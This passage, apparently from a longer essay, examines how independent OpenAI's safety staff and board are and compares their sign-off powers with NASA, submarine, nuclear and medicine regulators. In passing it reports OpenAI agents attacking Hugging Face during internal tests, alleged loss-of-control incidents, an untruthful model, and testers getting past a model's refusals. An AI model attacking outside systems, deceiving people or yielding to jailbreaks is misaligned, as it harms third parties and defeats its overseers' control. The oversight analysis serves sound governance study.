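OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The team ended in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which suggests that the public pledge helped him less than control of a budget would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained by August.

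In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for AI that could match people in all areas. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. Meyer adds that Brundage's job had been shrinking for some time as new executives took over parts of it. Until that autumn, safety researchers and commercial staff often took their disputes to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. This meant that someone senior heard the safety researchers' concerns, although Murati was also responsible for delivering products. She left shortly before Brundage did.

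#### Altman hands over safety and security

In March 2026 Sam Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, The Information reported. The safety teams went to Mark Chen, the head of research, and security went to Greg Brockman, the company's president.

This has some merit, because a chief executive who spends his days with investors has little time for safety staff and a strong reason to want good news from them. But Altman kept the final decision on releases while giving up the routine contact with safety staff that might have helped him recognise when to distrust a reassuring summary.

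The security half of the change soon left an employee worried about security with a reporting line that ended with Brockman, the person most responsible for revenue. He took over OpenAI's product teams in April, when Fidji Simo, who ran them, went on medical leave. Zeff reported in WIRED that Brockman kept the job when Simo stepped down in July, and also became responsible for how OpenAI sells its products. By August he was meeting more customers than ever and building a team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic among business customers, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

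The worst failures of 2026 were failures of containment. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees nothing changed. Staff also told the reporters that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was not closely involved.

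The article does not identify the executives who answered the emails, so it cannot show that Brockman's two roles caused the refusal. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Still, the executives' reply, as the employees describe it, is a very clear example of putting a deadline ahead of a safety objection.

#### Safety moves into research

In July, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted by Zeff, Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles had become much shorter and that coordinating safety work had never been harder. He told WIRED that safety should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

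Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product than one with its own reporting line, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* notes that Glaese herself reports to Chen. This was OpenAI's second merger of safety into research in less than two years.

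Chen and his critics mostly use different tests of independence. Chen makes a good argument about information. A safety officer who arrives before the company has spent the money on training can prevent far more than one who arrives a week before launch. His critics are concerned with appointment, pay and budget. OpenAI could have given Chen what he wanted without moving anybody, by entitling safety staff to attend research meetings, read training logs and comment on plans. However, people tell more to a colleague on their own team than to a visitor with a right of access.

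In August OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI told The Next Web that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Jain reported to Glaese, so a warning about a biological risk would pass through two more managers before it reached Chen. Supporters of dividing the work by subject say that warnings can get filed and forgotten in a central risk team.

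#### Research's interest in launching

Chen does not answer for revenue, and a head of research may have good reasons to resist a launch. Serving millions of customers uses computing power that researchers would like for experiments, and a model that goes wrong in public embarrasses the people who trained it.

Researchers still gain from launches. Launches bring in the money that pays for the next training run, and many researchers own shares. According to TechBriefly (2026), Chen told the Financial Times that combining research with deployment strengthens the company's science by speeding up feedback and learning. The same article reports that OpenAI refused or cut requests for resources from researchers whose work did not serve the main product, and that Altman had sent a "code red" memo in December 2025 calling for improvements to ChatGPT. A head of research in that company would find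 the launch calendar hard to ignore.

The conflict is stronger before public release, though. Research leaders decide which models to train, and they want the newest model for their own work as soon as it exists. A safety team under Glaese may be fairly independent of the people who want a public release, but hardly independent of those who want to start a training run or use the model inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of internal testing. If OpenAI wants to keep its safety staff in research, it most needs an approver from outside research for decisions about training and internal deployment.

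#### Changes since September

OpenAI has made several changes since September 2026, none of which moved the safety teams out of research. In October Aleksander Madry, the first head of the Preparedness team, returned to the company, having left in May. He works with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on how the pace of AI progress should affect the company's strategy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). This gives a safety specialist access to one of OpenAI's most senior people, but Pachocki is a research leader, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Madry can refuse a launch or a training run.

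The most important event for the reporting line came around the end of September, when OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). A week later the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

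Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny wrongdoing. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when the company was still working out its rules for such work. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case instead concerned an executive's email account that she could still see after asking for her access to be removed. All three say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak because nobody knows what is allowed.

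The letter gives one side of the story, and any company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But the three wrote to the oversight bodies after losing their jobs. A rule requiring the board's committee to hear such a case before any dismissal would have protected the company's secrets just as well, and the remaining staff would have known that their managers could not fire them over a safety dispute alone. Some staff were evidently not afraid before the dismissals, since the letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees, about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,500 The Information had counted in July, signed a petition for slowing the pace of development.

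In November OpenAI brought in outside assessors from four organisations. An employee who is afraid of a manager will find it difficult to speak to an assessor privately. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must bring in OpenAI before a conversation with anyone else who approaches them gets serious. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

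California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If the case reaches the exchange of documents, it may reveal more about OpenAI's reporting lines than the company has published.

### The three organisations on the five tests

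The table applies the five tests of independence to a Boeing unit member, to anyone at Uber who raised a safety concern before the crash, and to OpenAI's head of safety.

| Test | Boeing unit member, 2026 | Uber employee, March 2018 | OpenAI head of safety, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Boeing picks, the FAA must approve; Boeing remains the employer | The self-driving unit's managers | Research managers |
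| Who sets pay? | Boeing | The same managers | OpenAI; the exact arrangement is not public |
| Who controls the budget? | Boeing | The same managers | Research leaders, as far as outsiders can tell |
| What information do they see? | The design team's evidence; Boeing must now disclose more to the FAA | Whatever their own job showed them | Probably a great deal, and early |
| Who can override them? | The FAA may review an approval; a manager who interferes breaks the law | The executives running the programme | The chief executive or designee; the board may reverse |

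Boeing's engineers do best on these tests, almost entirely because the FAA must approve their appointment and can punish a manager who pressures them. They do badly on the test of pay, where the expert panel still found room for retaliation. Uber fails every test because it had not created the post.

OpenAI's head of safety has good access to information but is weakly placed in nearly every other respect. No public document gives the holder a veto, so the chief executive can decide otherwise without having to override one. Good information also seems to be less useful than it appears if the people who have it are nervous, as Boeing's history suggests, where several members of the unit knew about the ten-second simulator test.

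OpenAI could keep the safety teams in research, as Chen wants, and have the board's Safety and Security Committee appoint the head of safety, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. The staff would still work beside the same researchers. But part-time directors rarely see a head of safety at work, so at the annual review they would probably ask Chen how the head of safety had performed.

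## Independent technical approval in spaceflight, submarines, nuclear power and medicines

If the board appointed OpenAI's head of safety, research managers would find it harder to punish that person, but the company's executives would still decide what counts as safe enough. Organisations in spaceflight, submarines, nuclear power and medicine-making have tried to take some of that technical judgement away from whoever is responsible for the schedule.

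### Challenger

In 1986 NASA required a series of sign-offs before each Space Shuttle flight. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, managers at NASA's centres endorsed the certificates, and a headquarters official chaired a final review about two weeks before launch.

On 27 January engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26 °F. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, because cold rubber is stiff and might not seal in time. On the coldest earlier flight, with the seals at 53 °F, gas had blown soot past one of them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony on what happened that evening:

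1. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA in a teleconference that the Shuttle should not fly with the seals colder than 53 °F.
2. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Joe Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster would not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.
3. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 °F. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.
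4. Thiokol asked for five minutes alone and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they could see that nobody was listening.
5. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided in favour of launching.
6. Kilminster signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

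Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol had almost a veto, since Hardy had said he would not go against the contractor. The commission concluded that Thiokol gave it up to accommodate a major customer. Lund instead explained that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready, but that evening Thiokol's staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Boisjoly had no data to quantify his fear. OpenAI's new rule for alerts puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue.

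Mulloy could also waive safety limits on his own project. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly, on the boosters. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that the constraint existed.

NASA's safety staff played almost no part, and nobody invited them to the teleconference. The official responsible for safety at headquarters had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. At the centre in charge of the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. The safety staff missed a pattern in NASA's records, though the head of quality later admitted that the data, properly laid out, "just jumps off the page at you". Inspectors had found damage or leaks at this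 type of seal on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards.

### Columbia and the technical authority

NASA responded to Challenger by creating a new safety office at headquarters. On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Seven people died, as they had on Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that the new office had changed little.

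NASA's safety office signed the certificate that each Shuttle was ready to fly. But the Shuttle programme bought its safety work from staff at NASA's centres, so the programme's budget affected how much checking it received. Government auditors had criticised this kind of funding in 1990. One division chief in Houston simultaneously represented his centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters, and before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue against them in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information.

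In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" to each launch, alongside NASA and the contractor. The Columbia board thought this imperfect and went further, recommending that NASA set up a technical authority, an engineering body outside the programme. This body would own the programme's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quoted one board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins."

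An official with a veto over launch decides at the end, when everybody else is ready to fly. A technical authority decides much earlier what a seal has to withstand, and a manager who wants an exception has to ask the authority for it. Under this arrangement, Mulloy, who managed NASA's shuttle booster project, would have needed its agreement for each of his six waivers.

The board had also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that reviews US Air Force launches from the design stage and writes a letter confirming that each rocket is ready. Its reviewers had no cost or schedule targets to meet. About 2.9 per cent of these launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. Independent review can't explain all of this fivefold difference, since the Air Force could also choose well-tried rockets and pay for careful work.

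#### How NASA's system works now

NASA put its technical authority in the chief engineer's office. According to a status report on SpaceRef, an outside task group that checked NASA's response to the Columbia accident was satisfied that this took requirements out of the Shuttle managers' direct control. NASA has since divided the role between engineering, safety and health specialists. Under its 2021 programme rules, a programme manager can accept a safety risk only after the relevant authority agrees that it is acceptable and any people at risk consent. AI developers have no practical way to get consent from everyone a dangerous model might harm.

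NASA employees who think a decision is seriously wrong can register a formal dissent. They and the decision-maker write down the facts they agree on and their respective positions, and present the document to the next level of management. If the dispute continues, it can go up to NASA's administrator. The programme manager may continue the work in the meantime, at the programme's own risk, after informing the next level of the technical authority.

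The system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the Shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the Shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station, and the two officials did not press their objections further for the same reason. Discovery returned safely, but this is little evidence that the decision was right, because a launch with a 10 per cent risk of disaster would usually end safely too. Griffin did, however, know about the objections and overrule them in his own name, whereas in 1986 the most senior officials had not heard about the objections to launching Challenger.

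NASA (2026) changed the arrangement again in May, when it announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, was also serving as chief engineer. It says this gives engineering decisions autonomy. Kshatriya's seniority will make him hard to ignore, but he also runs NASA's centres, during a reorganisation that the administrator, Jared Isaacman, says will "accelerate mission delivery" (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026). The directorates that run the missions now report directly to Isaacman, so an engineer who takes a dissent to him will be appealing to the programmes' own boss.

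### SUBSAFE

In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod with 129 people on board. The most likely cause, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service, was a series of malfunctions that included a burst seawater pipe in the engine room. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that a shipyard had tested some of Thresher's pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14 per cent of them substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints may have been defective.

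Two months after the sinking, the US Navy started a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what gets it back to the surface. It divides power between three bodies:

- The programme manager controls the money and the schedule.
- The technical authority decides which designs are acceptable.
- The safety and quality assurance authority checks that the work meets the requirements.

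The programme manager can choose among acceptable designs but cannot relax a requirement unless both other bodies agree. Those bodies cannot spend the manager's budget, so all three usually have to negotiate.

The evidence is mostly about physical work. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy keeps an auditable record for each job, showing that someone authorised the work, that a qualified worker did it correctly with the right material, and that the system passed its test. Auditors examine each submarine before its sea trials and visit the shipyards and offices that do the work, according to a presentation by Eccles. In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea explains the expense of this process partly by cost and schedule pressure, and partly by the fact that an honest mistake can kill people just as malpractice can.

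The Navy let older submarines sail while they waited for certification, but limited how deep they could dive. AI developers could likewise respond to a refused sign-off by limiting a model's tools and access, as the head of safety did with M.

#### What the loss record can prove

Sullivan testified that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea.

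Three Navy submarines sank between 1946 and 1963, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 10 more by 2026. If sinkings happen at random, the chance of seeing one or none when the average is 10 is about 1 in 2,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the low number of losses under SUBSAFE. Using all 16 earlier losses would raise the expected number to about 21, but that comparison is too generous to SUBSAFE because many of the 16 were primitive boats from before the Second World War.

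Other changes over the same period could also have reduced losses. Nuclear submarines do not depend on the large batteries that had caused fires in earlier boats, steel and navigation improved, and the fleet shrank after the Cold War. The loss of Scorpion does not settle whether SUBSAFE prevented losses, because experts still dispute why it sank, and Sullivan himself said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

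In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents SUBSAFE as a model of a successful safety programme. She attributes its success to its narrow scope, division of powers, constant training and insistence on evidence that someone else can verify. Her explanation is persuasive, but the Navy introduced most of these features together, across the whole fleet, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The best direct evidence for the programme comes from a single accident in 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died of his injuries, but the submarine surfaced and reached port, which is the kind of recovery SUBSAFE exists to make possible.

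The programme has also weakened at least once. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that staff had begun treating requirements as goals and had become lax about how submarines were put together, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef. No submarine sank as a result. The safety office's own audits helped to reveal the problem, which is a good reason to employ people solely to check.

#### Naval Reactors

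Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, has no separate safety department, which complicates the case for having one. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), which compared the two organisations, found that Naval Reactors had built safety so thoroughly into ordinary work that it considered a safety office unnecessary. By 2003 the programme had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

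The safety record of Naval Reactors is stronger evidence than any AI developer could collect. As a rule of thumb, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For Naval Reactors, that upper limit is about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. A developer that released a model every 110 days would need nine years to make 30 releases, and a perfect record would rule out only accident rates above about 10 per cent per release.

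Naval Reactors integrates safety into its technical work, so Mark Chen could cite it in defence of putting OpenAI's safety staff inside research. But at Naval Reactors, every relevant technical manager and the programme manager must agree to critical decisions, so any of them can refuse. OpenAI has integrated its safety staff without giving them that right. Naval Reactors is also separate from the fleet, which wants the ships at sea, and its director serves for at least eight years.

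### Nuclear power

Civilian nuclear plants in the United States have separate quality staff, and the law comes unusually close to saying why. Criterion I of *10 CFR 50 Appendix B*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires these staff to report to a level of management high enough to give them authority and organisational freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". A copy of the rule that CustomsMobile checked for updates in August 2026 has the same wording.

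Quality staff verify work by inspecting and auditing it. Welders cannot inspect their own welds. Some jobs have hold points, where work cannot continue until a designated inspector consents, which gives the inspector approval power over that step. Quality staff also have the right to identify problems, recommend solutions and check that someone has carried them out.

However, the rule does not define "sufficient", and the company still pays these people. Executives can overrule them on matters that the licence does not settle, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine the company or halt the work.

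The rule failed at the Zimmer plant in Ohio. In 1981 the NRC fined its owner $200,000 after investigators found unreliable quality records and harassment of inspectors by construction workers. A year later the agency stopped safety-related construction, when the plant was about 97 per cent complete and most of the money had been spent. The company had a quality department throughout, but only the regulator was able to stop the project. The owners eventually converted the plant into a coal-fired power station.

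Financial pressure can also influence the regulator. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted another Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, to shut by 31 December so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. The agency's chairman disputed this. The owner's inquiry found that its quality staff had failed to catch the corrosion. That could have happened without anyone pressuring them, if they had come to share their colleagues' view of what was normal.

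### The Qualified Person

In the European Union, no batch of a medicine may go on sale until a named individual, called a Qualified Person, has certified it. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, so a company cannot simply carry on when the post is empty.

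The articles on the post fit together like this:

- Article 48 requires the company to have a Qualified Person.
- Article 49 sets the qualifications: normally a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related science, and two years' practical experience in testing medicines.
- Article 50 let some people who already did the job in the 1970s continue without the new qualifications.
- Article 51 makes the Qualified Person responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the government's permission to sell it. They must record this in a register that inspectors can examine for at least five years.
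- Article 52 has governments enforce these duties, and allows them to suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting them.

According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, the company appoints the Qualified Person, but the authorities must either register or approve the appointment, depending on the country.

For an ordinary batch, the production department makes the tablets and records each step, and the quality control laboratory tests samples. The Qualified Person reviews the records, test results and any problems, then signs the register. The warehouse can treat the batch as stock for sale only after that signature. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on certification, allows a Qualified Person to pass a batch after an unexpected deviation in manufacturing if the batch still meets its registered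 specifications and the deviation does not affect safety or quality.

European manufacturing rules also require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, so a production manager who is behind schedule cannot order the laboratory to repeat a test until the batch passes. Unlike M's head of safety, the Qualified Person therefore has evidence from someone who did not make the product.

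The Qualified Person has little independence from the company, which pays their salary and can dismiss them. Article 48 also allows a licence holder with the right qualifications to act as the Qualified Person, so the owner of a small firm can certify the firm's own products. A company may have several Qualified Persons, and a manager refused by one might try another. As with an airline dispatcher, the main protection is that no unqualified executive can sign instead.

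Even a conscientious signer can miss a danger that the specification does not cover. In 2018 European regulators recalled many blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan after finding NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in a Chinese supplier's product. The supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012. The required tests did not include one for NDMA, so for years Qualified Persons certified contaminated batches that appeared to meet every requirement.

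### A batch and a model

Batch certification is the closest existing form of sign-off to approving a model release. In both cases, someone has to decide whether a particular product may be released to the public, using evidence mostly produced by colleagues. The decision is hard to reverse, because a recall comes too late for tablets that patients have already taken and for model weights that have already been published. An AI developer could copy the register, the personal signature and the independent laboratory without waiting for scientific advances.

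A new frontier model is more like a new medicine than a new batch of an existing one. Every batch of valsartan should meet the same specification, set out in the marketing authorisation that regulators granted after trials on patients. The person who signs off a new frontier model has to decide whether the product is safe at all, and companies are not allowed to make that decision for their own medicines.

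The industries also differ in who controls the standard:

| Field | Who sets the safety standard? | Who can allow an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Technical authorities | Technical authorities; the administrator can overrule them |
| Submarines | The Navy's technical authority | The technical authority and the safety authority together |
| Nuclear plants | The NRC | The NRC |
| Medicines | Medicines regulators | Medicines regulators |
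| OpenAI | The chief executive, subject to the board | The chief executive, subject to the board |

A Qualified Person at OpenAI would certify models against a standard that the chief executive could change. An organisation can separate control of the standard from control of the schedule without waiting for an outside regulator, as NASA and the Navy have done, although both are public bodies without shareholders.

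Testing a model is also harder than testing a batch of tablets. If one tablet in 100 is defective, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one defective tablet (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Attackers, however, choose their prompts deliberately, so a model might refuse 300 malicious requests from the test team and then comply with the first one that a determined user has spent a week composing.

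Medicine makers face a milder version of this problem with rare defects. A standard sterility test opens about 20 vials from a large batch. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, the test has only a 2 per cent chance of including a contaminated vial. The Qualified Person therefore relies heavily on evidence about how the factory sterilised the vials. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed for training could provide similar evidence about how it built a model, but nobody understands why a model behaves well nearly as well as engineers understand why heat kills bacteria.

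A developer could still use a Qualified Person more narrowly, to certify that each deployed version of an approved model is the one the evaluators tested, with the same safeguards switched on and no new access to tools. This check would catch a filter that a product team had quietly relaxed, but it would not show whether the original approval was wise.

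## Boards and trustees that can overrule management

OpenAI's chief executive sets the company's safety standard and can allow exceptions to it, and only the board of directors can overrule these decisions. A board is usually the last body inside a company that can refuse a launch, and it can also dismiss the executive who wants one. But outside directors work part-time, and they learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise.

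### What a board needs before it can stop a launch

In the example of model M, the board's safety committee could block a launch only if the chief executive had overruled the head of safety. The two agreed on a condition instead, so the committee had a valid veto that it could not use, and nobody had to tell it that testers had got past M's refusals about one time in twenty.

To use such a power, directors need several things:

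- Information that does not pass only through the chief executive, such as reports straight from the testers.
- Authority to stop a release without having to dismiss anyone first.
- Advisers who work for the board and can say whether a test result means what management claims.
- Enough support to survive a conflict with investors and staff.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the authority but very little of the rest.

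### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI was a company controlled by a nonprofit, whose board had six members, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

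Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley testified by video in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder, took OpenAI to trial over its turn towards profit. She said the directors had no "high degree of confidence that we were informed", and that this worried them more because the stakes were about to rise (Courthouse News). Altman told the same court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026), but its verdict on Musk's claims did not settle who was right in 2023.

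Staff and investors opposed Altman's dismissal before the board had explained it in detail. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned in less than a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

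The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anybody work for his replacement. They also gave almost no reasons, which meant asking 770 people to trust them over a popular chief executive. If they had published two or three documented examples, some of the staff might have hesitated, though I doubt anyone can say how many.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous launch. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. McCauley's account suggests that trust and safety are hard to separate, since directors who cannot rely on what they are told cannot judge safety.

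Directors hesitate to use a drastic power because they could lose their seats if they try and fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a launch would avert an expected loss of 300, and that directors who fail to block it lose the chance to avert another 700 of harm later. They should try only if their chance of winning is above 70 per cent, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.7 × 300 = 0.3 × 700). A request for two more weeks of testing puts nobody's seat at risk, so directors can make it on much weaker evidence.

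### From advice to a power to halt releases

A month after Altman's return, OpenAI introduced guidelines that allowed its board to hold back a model even if the company's leadership had judged it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee followed on 28 May 2024, as the company began training its next frontier model. At first it was hardly a check on management. Altman was one of its four directors, alongside D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chair, Bret Taylor. OpenAI also put five of its own technical and policy staff on the committee, including the chief scientist and the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

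In September 2024 Altman left OpenAI's safety committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company dealt with the committee's concerns. In four months it had gone from advising to holding something close to a veto, but the board had granted that power and could presumably withdraw it.

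### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made the committee's power harder to withdraw. The company's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

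Two state attorneys general had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. Both agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The main ones for safety sign-off are these:

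- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
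- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, a second director must serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- California must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

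The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the thresholds. This power fills a gap because the committee could use it to stop a model as untruthful as GPT-6.1 Astra, even if that model had passed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

The rule about the mission is stricter than it may look. In the earlier example, directors who cared only about profit would accept a 50 per cent risk of an accident. Suppose that users also gain 100 from the release. Directors who are not allowed to count shareholders' money must leave out the company's gain of 100 and its loss of 200. They compare the users' gain of 100 with the outsiders' loss of 1,800, and would accept a risk of at most about 5.6 per cent (100 ÷ 1,800).

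Directors still have to decide what counts as a safety question, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether money influenced their estimate of the risk. The Foundation also has a financial interest, since it funds its grants from shares that were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

Critics also doubted that the Foundation would stand up to a company run by the same people. Page Hedley, a former employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, pointed out that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

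### How the committee has used its power

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 partly answers Weissman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays. He said that nobody had pushed back.

These interventions appear to work, and directors can make them without risking a fight with management. It is less clear how much the committee would dare to ask for. Management may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because the delays were short. Kolter did not say publicly which models were delayed or what the committee had found.

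The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, published the testimony in a report on how OpenAI has kept its promises. The group found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation, although the Foundation can halt the company's releases.

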